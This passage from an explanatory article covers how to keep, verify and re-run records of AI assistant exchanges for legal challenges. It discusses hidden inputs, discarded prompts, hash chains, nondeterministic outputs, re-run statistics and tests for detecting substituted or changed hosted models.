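Providers withhold the model's reasoning as well as its input. Where the developer gets only a summary of the reasoning trace, as with some of Anthropic's models, the record should label it as a summary, because it may omit the step that mattered. OpenAI lets developers request the trace in encrypted form. They can store it and send it back with the next question so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning, but they can't read it. A litigant could ask a court to make OpenAI decrypt a stored trace, provided the company still has the key. Even a full trace might not show what produced the answer.

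Some of these omissions leave signs in an ordinary log. An answer may mention a fact that appears nowhere in the prompt, or refer to an earlier chat. If the developer's log includes token counts, they provide more systematic evidence. If the analyst's prompt is about 1,500 tokens long and the log lists 6,200 input tokens, about 4,700 came from elsewhere, though the count doesn't show what they contained. A provider may also leave its own additions out of the count, so a match doesn't prove that the model received only the prompt.

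The best remedy is for the developer to save the full request when sending it and to ask the provider for everything it will return. OpenAI returns the list of sources behind a web search and the passages found by a file search only if the developer requests them. A developer who didn't request this material at the time can't count on getting it later.

### Attempts that nobody kept

Suppose the analyst had asked the question in twenty different wordings and saved only the last exchange. That exchange would be genuine and complete in every field, including the hidden ones, but it would still give a false impression of the evidence.

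If each wording has a 5% chance of producing a false finding, and the trials are independent, the probability that at least one of the twenty does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. Different wordings of one question aren't really independent, because the same model reads the same accounts each time. If all twenty always gave the same answer, the probability would stay at 5%, and in practice it will usually be somewhere in between. But someone who sees only the successful wording has no way to tell how many others there were.

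Re-running the saved prompt doesn't help much. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that the reported set-up may well give similar results again, since the researcher selected it for producing them. *P-hacking* is the practice of trying different analyses until one reaches statistical significance.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a scientific conclusion. They took 37 text-labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. For these tasks they wrote 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones. 18 models then labelled the texts, using 199 prompts in total and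 at least five for each task, which produced 13 million labels. For every hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual 5% significance level.

Conclusions based on the models' labels often differed from those based on human labels. Baumann and colleagues averaged the error rates for cases where the human labels showed an effect and cases where they showed none. The average ranged from about 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. These errors can occur without bad intent, since the figures are for a researcher who picks a reasonable model and prompt at random.

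A researcher who chooses the model and prompt after seeing the results can do far more damage. Where the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one in 94.4% of cases. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%, which is still very high for choices a reviewer would find respectable. Where there was a real effect, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%.

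These numbers also illustrate how far from independent real trials are. A single combination gave a false positive about 26% to 33% of the time, depending on the model. If the errors had been independent, having at least 90 combinations to choose from would have made a false positive almost certain for every hypothesis. The actual figure was 94.4%, which suggests that for some hypotheses almost no combination gives a false positive.

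There are a few reasons not to apply the figures directly to other work. The human labels are only a sample, so a result just above the significance threshold with human labels and just below it with a model's labels counts as an error even though little has changed. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they persisted well away from it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and larger models did better than small ones. Whether a prompt was detailed or brief, or included examples, explained less than 1% of the variation that the team's statistical model could account for. Discarded prompts could still matter, because wording that makes little difference on average may change an individual result, and someone hunting for a particular result could try prompts until one produced it.

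Baumann and colleagues recommend documenting every combination of model and prompt that a researcher tried, and *preregistering* the choices, which means publishing them before seeing any results. But researchers can try prompts on an existing model first and then register the one they prefer. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the next suitable model to come out, because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet.

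The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was what share of peer reviews from 2020 came from AI, which is presumably zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. The second was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be true about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, about 73% of the set-ups that gave a false result on one model did not do so on the next. In the part of the test that the researchers had preregistered, seven set-ups had given a false result on the previous model, and six of them did not do so on its successor.

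This is encouraging, but the calorie test probably makes the method look better than it is. The test used 100 pairs of days and counted a set-up as successful if the model picked the second day at least 53% of the time. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so some of the effects that vanished may have been chance results that would have vanished anyway. The method also suits researchers, who can wait for a new model, better than analysts who need an answer today.

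For records that already exist, a challenger has to look for signs of missing attempts. A prompt may correct something that isn't in the log, such as "this time leave out the parent company", or be oddly specific for a first try. The best check is a count from a source that the user can't edit, such as the provider's bill or the developer's request log. If these show twenty requests in one afternoon and the record contains one, the challenger can ask about the other nineteen. The "experimental prompts" that CLF said it had not stored in the Shell case may have been harmless, but Shell can't tell without them or a count of them.

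An abandoned prompt is worth keeping if the analyst saw its output before deciding to try again. The output is worth keeping too, with a line on why it wasn't good enough. If the analyst only fixed a typing error before seeing an answer, the earlier prompt can be left out, because the analyst wasn't choosing one answer over another.

### Changes made afterwards

An exported chat is usually an ordinary text file, and anyone can change "moderate" to "high" in it. The simplest protection is a *hash*, a short code that software computes from a text. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character code for a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one. If the firm had sent the supplier a hash of the chat on the day of the decision, the supplier could later hash any file the firm produced and check whether the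 two codes matched.

A *hash chain* extends this to a sequence of entries by computing each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. The audit trail software that Ojewale and colleagues built works this way. The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. The analyst's exchange might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Input to the hash | Hash |
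|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt: "Is this supplier a credit risk?" | Entry 1 and "GENESIS" | 4c1e |
| 2 | Output: "The credit risk is moderate." | Entry 2 and 4c1e | 9b07 |
| 3 | Analyst's note: "Turn the supplier down." | Entry 3 and 9b07 | e25a |

Suppose someone changes "moderate" to "high" in the second entry. An auditor who recomputes the chain still gets 4c1e for the first entry, but gets 71d8 instead of 9b07 for the second. A more careful forger would replace 9b07 with 71d8. The third entry would then fail, because its hash was computed from 9b07, but the forger can recompute that hash too. The altered chain is then consistent, but its last hash is no longer e25a, so an auditor can detect the forgery only if someone outside the forger's control has kept a copy of e25a.

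Deleting the end of the chain is even easier. If the third entry is removed, the first two still pass the check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this holds only if the auditor also knows the last hash or the number of entries. They suggest stronger protections, such as digital signatures and lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service. Another protection is *append-only* storage, which lets users add entries but not edit or delete them. It protects the log better when the person whose conduct is in question doesn't administer it.

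A hash can confirm that a text matches the original, but it can't restore a lost text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that logs the time, model, temperature, seed and token counts of every model call. To limit the data it holds, the tool by default stores the prompt and response only as hashes. If nobody keeps the text elsewhere, the log proves that an exchange took place at a certain time but doesn't show its content. Very short texts are an exception because they can be guessed. Anyone who suspects that the output was "high", "moderate" or "low" can hash all three words and see which one matches, so a bare hash doesn't keep a one-word answer private.

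A matching hash is strong evidence that the text is the same. However, an extra space or a different kind of line break changes the hash, so a genuine chat can fail the test if somebody pasted it into a word processor. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for the original file.

Hashes can't reveal that a session was never logged. If the analyst had tried the first nineteen wordings on a personal phone, the firm's hash chain would contain only the twentieth and still pass every check. A firm can reduce this risk by sending all requests through a single gateway that logs each one before passing it on, but the gateway wouldn't log requests made on the phone.

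### A fuller record of a single exchange

Storage is rarely a good reason to keep less text. The analyst's prompt and the reply take up perhaps 10 kilobytes, so a firm with a thousand such exchanges a day would fill less than 4 gigabytes a year. Long conversations can take much more space because each request repeats everything before it. Saving the full context at every turn of a twenty-turn chat stores 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text instead of 20. The developer can avoid this by storing each turn once and recording which turns, and which version of each, went into each request.

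Privacy is a more serious objection. The chat contains a supplier's accounts, and other chats will contain medical details, legal advice or an employee's half-formed thoughts. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping metadata instead of raw text where possible, and warn against using logs to monitor workers. But a log without the text is of little use to the supplier. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text under restricted access for as long as someone might challenge the decision, and only hashes and counts after that.

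| Field | Who holds it | Gap it closes | Privacy and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output in full | User, developer and usually provider | Gives a hash something to confirm | Often confidential; small |
| System prompt as sent | Developer; provider for its own chat products | Unseen input | May reveal trade secrets; small if stored once per version |
| Memory and earlier turns as sent | Developer or provider | Unseen input | Can expose unrelated chats, so restrict access; grows with each turn unless stored once |
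| Retrieved passages and search results | Provider; developer if requested in time | Unseen input | May include other people's data; the largest field, so keep only what the model received |
| Model requested and model that answered | Developer for the request; provider for the router's choice | Unseen routing | Little privacy risk; tiny |
| Sampling settings, with "unknown" where the provider won't tell | Developer; provider for defaults | Unseen settings | Little privacy risk; tiny |
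| Reasoning summary or encrypted trace | Provider holds the original; developer may hold either form | Withheld reasoning, in part | May repeat private details from the prompt; can be longer than the answer |
| Earlier attempts, their outputs and why the user rejected them | User; developer's request log for the text | Discarded attempts | Exposes tentative thinking; modest |
| Number of requests in the period | Developer or provider | Discarded attempts and some unlogged sessions | Reveals working habits but no content; tiny |
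| Time and request identifier | Developer and provider | Later alteration, by allowing a match with the provider's copy | Reveals working hours; tiny |
| Chained hashes, with the latest one held outside the firm | Developer and an outside party | Later alteration | Short texts are guessable; 32 bytes per entry |

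## Running the same prompts again

Suppose the supplier's lawyer has everything the model received, including the hidden text, and the provider still offers the same snapshot. The lawyer's expert sends the prompt again, and this time the assistant rates the credit risk as moderate. This can easily happen even if the firm's record is genuine and complete.

### Why the same input can give different answers

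The simplest reason a re-run can give a different output is that the software deliberately samples tokens at random. At a temperature of 1, the model in the earlier example had a 57% chance of writing "high", so a re-run had a 43% chance of producing something else. The whole output should repeat if the developer fixes the seed, or sets the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but it often doesn't because the scores themselves can change slightly between runs.

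They change because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add *a* = 1000, *b* = 4 and *c* = 4.

(*a* + *b*) + *c*: 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000. Adding the other 4 gives 1000 again.

*a* + (*b* + *c*): 4 + 4 = 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Three digits is close to the real precision, since many models run in a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three. Each score depends on many thousands of additions, and changing their order can alter the last digits of the result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, though the true sum is always zero.

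Such tiny differences change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two answers to the same question that diverge at one word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. At a temperature of zero the model picks the most probable token, so the two runs wrote different words and continued from different contexts.

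Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this noise on four small models and several kinds of chip. The noise was substantial for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1. This helps explain why some answers stay the same over many runs while others change. So the token probabilities from a single run, if the developer saved them, give a rough idea of how easily the answer could have been different.

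### How other people's requests affect the answer

Rounding explains why the order of additions matters, but not why the order changes. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes to the many parts of a GPU finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause. When the lab ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

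The main cause is the number of requests the server processes at once. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a *batch*. If the batch is large, each core of the chip can work through a whole sum. If it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore how the results are rounded. No text passes between users' requests, but the analyst's answer can still depend on how busy the server was, which the analyst can't see or record.

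To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The lab then replaced the parts of the software whose results depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 outputs were identical.

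In the original set-up, the most common output made up only 7.8% of the total, so a re-run had less than an 8% chance of matching an earlier output word for word. An auditor who required an exact match would have rejected more than nine in ten genuine records. Yet where the outputs first diverged, they didn't disagree about Feynman, because Queens is part of New York City.

The hardware also affects the output. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models at a temperature of zero in twelve configurations, using two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. For a model of similar size that doesn't write long reasoning, it was under 2 points. A long reasoning trace has more places where the top candidate tokens are almost equally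 likely, and after an early difference there is more text in which the outputs can diverge further.

### Different wording and different conclusions

The lawyer wants to know whether the verdict changes, and counting distinct texts doesn't show that. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran prompts such as requests for gardening advice 20 or 30 times each on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of zero, the number of distinct texts averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama, or roughly five to seven versions of each answer from the first model and two or three from the second. Harmless changes to the prompt's wording raised the figures to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every text was new. Both models are old and small, and the study compared only words, so it doesn't show how often the advice changed.

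*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) measured the consistency of conclusions across a much newer and wider set of models. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Each problem came in four versions, and every model attempted each version five times at temperature zero. Akimitsu scored consistency as 1 if the final answer never changed over the five attempts, and subtracted 0.2 for each change. The average score was between 0.86 and 0.88, depending on the version, or 0.6 to 0.7 changes per set of five attempts. The final answer usually stayed the same when a prompt was run again, but changes were common enough that one would not be surprising.

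These problems are hard, and a simpler question would probably produce more consistent answers. Some of the variation may also come from OpenRouter, the gateway Akimitsu used, which passes each request to a company hosting the model. Two attempts could have run on different companies' hardware, and the temperature setting may not always have worked. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the gateway ignores temperature settings for that model, and any of the 38 models with the same restriction would have run at its provider's default temperature.

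### What users can still control

Users have less control over sampling than they did two years ago. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the newest version of its API, dated 21 October 2026, rejects any request that sets the temperature or either of two related sampling settings. Earlier versions reject values other than the default on Claude 4.7 and later models. Users can therefore set the temperature to zero only on older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, through an older version of the API.

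The main setting left to adjust in Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest generally available model, is the *effort level*, which controls how deeply the model reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists five levels. The default is high for Fable 5.2 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a log that omits the effort level is ambiguous unless the reader knows which default applied.

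The same guide describes a problem with replaying a conversation from another account. In a conversation of several turns, the developer sends the model's stored reasoning back with each new message. Reasoning from Fable 5.2 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If the supplier's expert replays the conversation from an unlinked account, Anthropic's software removes the reasoning before the model receives it. The request still succeeds, so the expert would be testing a different context without any obvious warning. A re-run of a long conversation should therefore go through the firm's own account, perhaps with both sides watching.

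When OpenAI introduced its seed setting, which is now deprecated, it promised only a best effort at repeatable outputs. It said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the *fingerprint*, a code for the configuration of the provider's servers, all matched. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, which covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs vary more. In its example, GPT-4o is asked three times, with the same seed, for a story about the beginning of the universe. The first two openings are identical, and the third differs from them after two sentences.

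OpenAI is also dropping the temperature setting from its reasoning models. On its current reference page, the company says only that support for each setting depends on the model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Developers who tested the models one by one found that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, and posted their results on the company's forum under the title *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

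A log entry of "temperature 0" proves only that someone requested that setting, because some systems reject it and others accept it but ignore it. Anyone planning a re-run should check the documentation for the exact model and interface and save a copy with the results, since the documentation changes often.

### Systems that do repeat exactly

Someone who controls both the hardware and the software can make a model repeat its outputs exactly. The model then runs more slowly, because software that must always add numbers in the same order can't rearrange its work to suit the load. In a Thinking Machines Lab test with a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, and the version that repeats exactly took 42 seconds.

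Other developers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a free program for running open-weight models. In 50 trials at a temperature of zero, normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, depending on the test. Deterministic mode produced one output in every test but took about 34% longer on average. It also accepts a seed for each request, so outputs can repeat even at higher temperatures. At its launch in September 2025, it covered a limited range of models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

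Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, report even better figures for a system that their company sells. Over 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, every result matched to the last bit, and the specially written core routines kept 95% to 98% of the usual speed. No results matched between two different types of GPU, but this is less serious than it sounds. The comparison covered the model's raw scores as well as its text, so a difference in the seventh decimal place of a score counted as a mismatch even if every word was the same. Still, a record meant to be repeated exactly should name the type of GPU and the software versions. Repeating the run also requires sound hardware, as Alves and colleagues traced some early mismatches to faulty memory chips.

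A less demanding alternative is to calculate with more digits. When Yuan and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, the 9-point standard deviation fell to zero. On other tests, a few tenths of a point remained, so the method makes flips rare but doesn't rule them out.

For open-weight models, an auditor can avoid much of the problem by checking the recorded answer one token at a time. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) fed the recorded text into a trusted copy of the model and compared each token with the one the copy would have generated using the same seed. More than 98% of tokens matched. If 99% match, a 300-token answer still contains about three mismatches. In an ordinary re-run, the first mismatch could change the rest of the answer, but here the copy continues from the recorded text, so a mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

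Reproducing an output exactly is good evidence that the record is authentic, but it shows very little about how much more likely that answer was than the alternatives. If "high" has a probability of 50.1% and "moderate" has 49.9%, a deterministic system at a temperature of zero will answer "high" every time, so twenty identical outputs are no more informative than one. The expert has to vary the seed or the wording to find out how close the decision was.

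### How to carry out a re-run

Before sending anything, the expert should write down what counts as the same conclusion. For the analyst's question, "high" obviously counts and "low" doesn't, but the expert also has to decide how to treat "moderate to high" and refusals. For numbers, the expert has to set a tolerance. The three figures Judge Schopf got from Copilot agree to within 1% but not to within one cent. An expert who makes these choices after reading the outputs can push the result in either direction, even unintentionally. It helps if the person who sorts the answers doesn't know the recorded answer.

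Whoever repeats the prompts also has to fix the number of runs in advance, so that they can't stop when the result looks good. Each run should start a fresh conversation, with any memory feature turned off unless it was part of the original context. Spreading the runs over several days is better than sending them within one minute, because runs sent together may share server load or even a stored answer.

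The result is the share of runs that agree with the record, along with an interval for the true rate. Suppose the recorded output is "high" and 18 of 20 runs match it. The share is 90%, but with only 20 runs, the exact 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) extends from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the true rate at which 18 or more matches would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would. More runs narrow the interval, but slowly.

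| Runs | Runs that agree | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to more than 99% |
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |

With 18 out of 20, the firm can fairly say that the assistant would have answered "high" more often than not, but not that it nearly always would have. If that difference matters to the dispute, the firm could do a hundred runs for about $13. This assumes 6,200 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each, at Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

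The interval covers only random variation between outputs under the conditions of the re-run. It doesn't account for missing context, or for changes the provider has made to the model or its software since the original answer.

The last step is to repeat the test with harmless rewordings, such as "Does this supplier pose a credit risk?" in place of "Is this supplier a credit risk?", leaving the accounts unchanged. The expert should write the rewordings before seeing any results and ask someone else to confirm that they mean the same thing. Suppose five rewordings, with 20 runs each, give "high" 17, 19, 6, 18 and 16 times. The expert should report each wording separately, because the pooled figure of 76% would hide how much the third result differs from the others. Pooling would also make the interval too narrow, because it would treat the runs as a hundred independent trials when they involve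 only five wordings. An answer that depends on how the question is phrased is a weak basis for turning down a supplier, even if the analyst's own wording gives it 18 times out of 20.

### When no re-run matches the record

Now suppose that none of the 20 runs comes out "high". If the true rate of "high" is *p*, the probability of seeing none in 20 runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

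*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

No match in 20 runs is compatible with the model giving the recorded answer up to about 14% of the time. The answer was unusual, at least under the conditions of the re-run, but an answer that the model gives one time in ten would fail to appear in 20 runs about 12% of the time. To lower the 14% limit to 1%, the expert would need about 300 runs without a match.

If re-runs don't reproduce the recorded answer, that doesn't show the firm made it up, because people don't choose at random which records to challenge. Suppose the firm asked about 1,000 suppliers and the model gave 5% of them a harsher verdict than it usually would. About 50 suppliers would then have a genuine record that re-runs tend not to reproduce, and those suppliers would be the most likely to bring a challenge. The provider's own copy of the exchange, or a hash lodged on the day, would be far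 better evidence of fabrication than any number of re-runs.

The result does give the lawyer good reason to ask how many times the analyst tried, since even a rare answer will probably turn up if someone asks often enough. An unusual answer and a provider's log showing twenty requests that afternoon would be much more damaging together than either would be alone.

### Agreement and truth

If all 20 runs agree with the record, they give the firm's conclusion far less support than 20 independent opinions would, because they all come from the same model. If the model misreads a column of figures because of something in its training, it will probably misread it in most of the runs.

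Akimitsu's results show that models can answer consistently and still be wrong. The models' consistency was close to 0.87, but only 52.5% of their answers were correct. On the hardest problem without distracting text, the 38 models were right about once in 380 attempts. Adding an irrelevant passage to the problems lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points but left average consistency almost unchanged. Models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent because they kept returning the same wrong answer.

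Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If half the runs produce "high" and half produce "low", at least half of them are wrong, whatever the truth about the supplier. A low rate of agreement therefore limits how accurate the model can be on that question, but a high rate doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy.

A single failed re-run is weak evidence against a record. If the model gives the recorded verdict 90% of the time, one re-run in ten will fail to match it even though the record is genuine. Some challengers will still argue that one failure discredits the record, because a reliable method gives the same answer twice. That argument has some force against the method, as it did in *Matter of Weber*, since an analyst who relies on one answer without checking how much the answers vary is taking a risk. One failure also refutes a claim that the assistant always answers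 "high", provided the context and the snapshot were the same. But a single re-run can't show whether the model gives the recorded verdict 90% or 10% of the time, so a firm that re-runs the prompt once and gets a match has proved just as little.

The objection is strongest when the original answer came from a system built to reproduce its outputs exactly. If the record names the seed, GPU type and software versions, and a re-run under the same conditions gives different text, something other than random sampling must have caused the difference. The cause could be an altered record, a missing line of context or a faulty memory chip, so the expert should repeat the test on a second machine before accusing anyone of tampering.

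## Establishing which model answered, and what to do once it is withdrawn

Re-running a prompt is informative about the original answer only if the same model produces both answers, and the analyst's record may not identify that model. If the version field contains only "GPT-4o", for example, the record is ambiguous, because Microsoft's retirement schedule for its Azure cloud lists three versions of GPT-4o, dated May, August and November 2024. A record that gives only an alias is ambiguous in the same way.

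A product name is vaguer still, because a product can change while the model inside it stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default effort level from high to medium, which it reversed on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April the company added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Developers who called the same models through Anthropic's API were not affected. Someone who checked a Claude Code answer from early April by sending the prompt to the API would therefore have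 used the same model, but not under the conditions that produced the answer.

### Same name, different behaviour

A dated snapshot name identifies the weights but not the machines that run them. In August and early September 2025, three faults at Anthropic degraded the output of several Claude models whose names stayed the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one fault sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted the output of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, and of two Opus models for part of that time. The third, a compiler bug, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the symptoms included Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts.

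An analyst would notice a stray Thai character, but a misrouted request could return a fluent answer that was slightly worse, and the log would look normal. A re-run a month later would not have reproduced the fault, because the servers had been repaired by then. The expert should therefore compare the date of the recorded answer with the provider's incident reports, such as Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). A matching date doesn't prove that the fault affected a particular answer, since even in the worst hour about five in six requests to Sonnet 4 were routed correctly.

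Differences between hosts can last much longer. Many companies sell access to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's own service. The measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *H* + *M*)

*B* is the number of requests on which both services call a tool, *H* the number on which only the other host does, and *M* the number on which only Moonshot's does. Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service averaged 84%, because outputs vary even on the same service. In a test on 15 November 2025, most hosts reached the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable, but Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. The model called a tool 644 times at Nebius and 1,274 times at Moonshot, so a score of 50.6% means that both called a tool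 on only about 485 requests.

A host could pass this test and still do badly on another. At Together, 28% of the tool calls broke the required format, while none did at Moonshot. Moonshot advises hosts to add software that enforces the format, so this gap probably comes more from the surrounding software than from the weights. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a free program for running open-weight models, describes an engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM as "broken".

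Moonshot sells access to Kimi and uses its own service as the standard. Its scores therefore measure resemblance to that service, which is not quite the same as quality but is what matters for a re-run. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd benchmark results to users choosing the wrong sampling settings, but says differences between Moonshot's service and other hosts are also widespread. Some hosts of open-weight models compress the weights, for example by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. This compression, called *quantization*, saves memory but can change the answers, and the model's name often stays the same.

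*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often hosted models change without notice. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They counted a large, sudden shift in the average probabilities as a suspected change. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, 34 of them in open-weight models. None occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but one affected GPT-4o on Azure.

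No provider confirmed any of the changes, and the method can't distinguish new weights from new software. Still, if a suspected change falls between the original answer and the re-run, the lawyer has a good reason to distrust the comparison. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but they require token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by searching for prompts on which the top tokens are nearly tied, so that even a small change to the model visibly alters how often each token appears.

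### Testing whether the named model wrote the text

Sometimes the model name is false. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers. At one, the model sold as GPT-4o mini behaved more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On a competition mathematics test, Qwen scores 3.3% and the real GPT-4o mini scores 14.4%, but their scores on a test of graduate-level science are within 2 points of each other, so some customers would hardly have noticed the difference.

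Asking a model for its name doesn't establish which model answered. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that with a suitable system prompt every substitute identified itself as the model it was replacing.

A better test compares two sets of outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to the service in question and to a trusted copy of the model, and ask whether outputs differ more between the two sets than within each. Their statistic is

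*D* = *S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(service, service) − 2*S*(trusted, service)

where *S* is the average similarity of two outputs to the same prompt, measured by how many positions hold the same token. Suppose two outputs from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 12, and one from each agree at 9. Then *D* = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain a 6, the tester shuffles the outputs between the two sets many times and recalculates *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the two sets come from different distributions.

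With about ten outputs for each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on commercial hosts of four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* The auditor repeats five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or a colour, because each model has its own pattern of answers. An audit takes 250 requests, costs less than five cents on the models they priced, and can use reference answers that the auditor collected earlier. But some changes in settings make the test reject a service that is running the right model, so after a rejection the auditor still has to find out whether the model was substituted.

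Both methods need many new outputs from the service, so they test the model it is running now. The lawyer has only one old text. Tian's own test, LINEUP, is closer to the lawyer's problem. The tester sends the recorded conversation to the official model several times, then ranks the recorded and new replies together by how typical each is of that model. If the same model wrote all of them under the same conditions, the recorded reply is equally likely to take any rank.

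The new replies must continue the recorded conversation because models imitate the style of text already in their context. When a DeepSeek model took over a conversation Claude Sonnet had begun, the share of its replies that a text classifier recognised as not Sonnet's fell from 97% to 72%. LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions after four replies, using four new replies for comparison each time, and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine conversations.

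A single reply is much harder to judge. With *m* new replies and a significance level of α, the chance of catching a substitute from one recorded reply is at most (*m* + 1)α. With four new replies and a 5% level, this is 25%, however different the substitute is. The expert would need 19 new replies for the limit to reach 100% for the analyst's single exchange. The test also assumes that nobody picked the recorded reply from a larger set. If the analyst had kept the strangest of twenty answers, LINEUP might flag a genuine output.

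### Recomputing the recorded text

Karvonen and colleagues' token-by-token check, Token-DiFR, gives much stronger evidence where it is possible. It relies on a sampling method used by many programs, which add a random number to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so a *verifier* (whoever checks the record) can recreate them using the same seed.

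The verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the recorded prompt and answer as one text. The copy calculates the scores at every position, which is faster than writing the answer again because it can process many tokens at once. At each position the verifier adds the recreated random numbers, notes which token comes out on top, and measures how far the recorded token falls short of it:

δ = (*z*ᵥ + *T* *g*ᵥ) − (*z*ᵣ + *T* *g*ᵣ)

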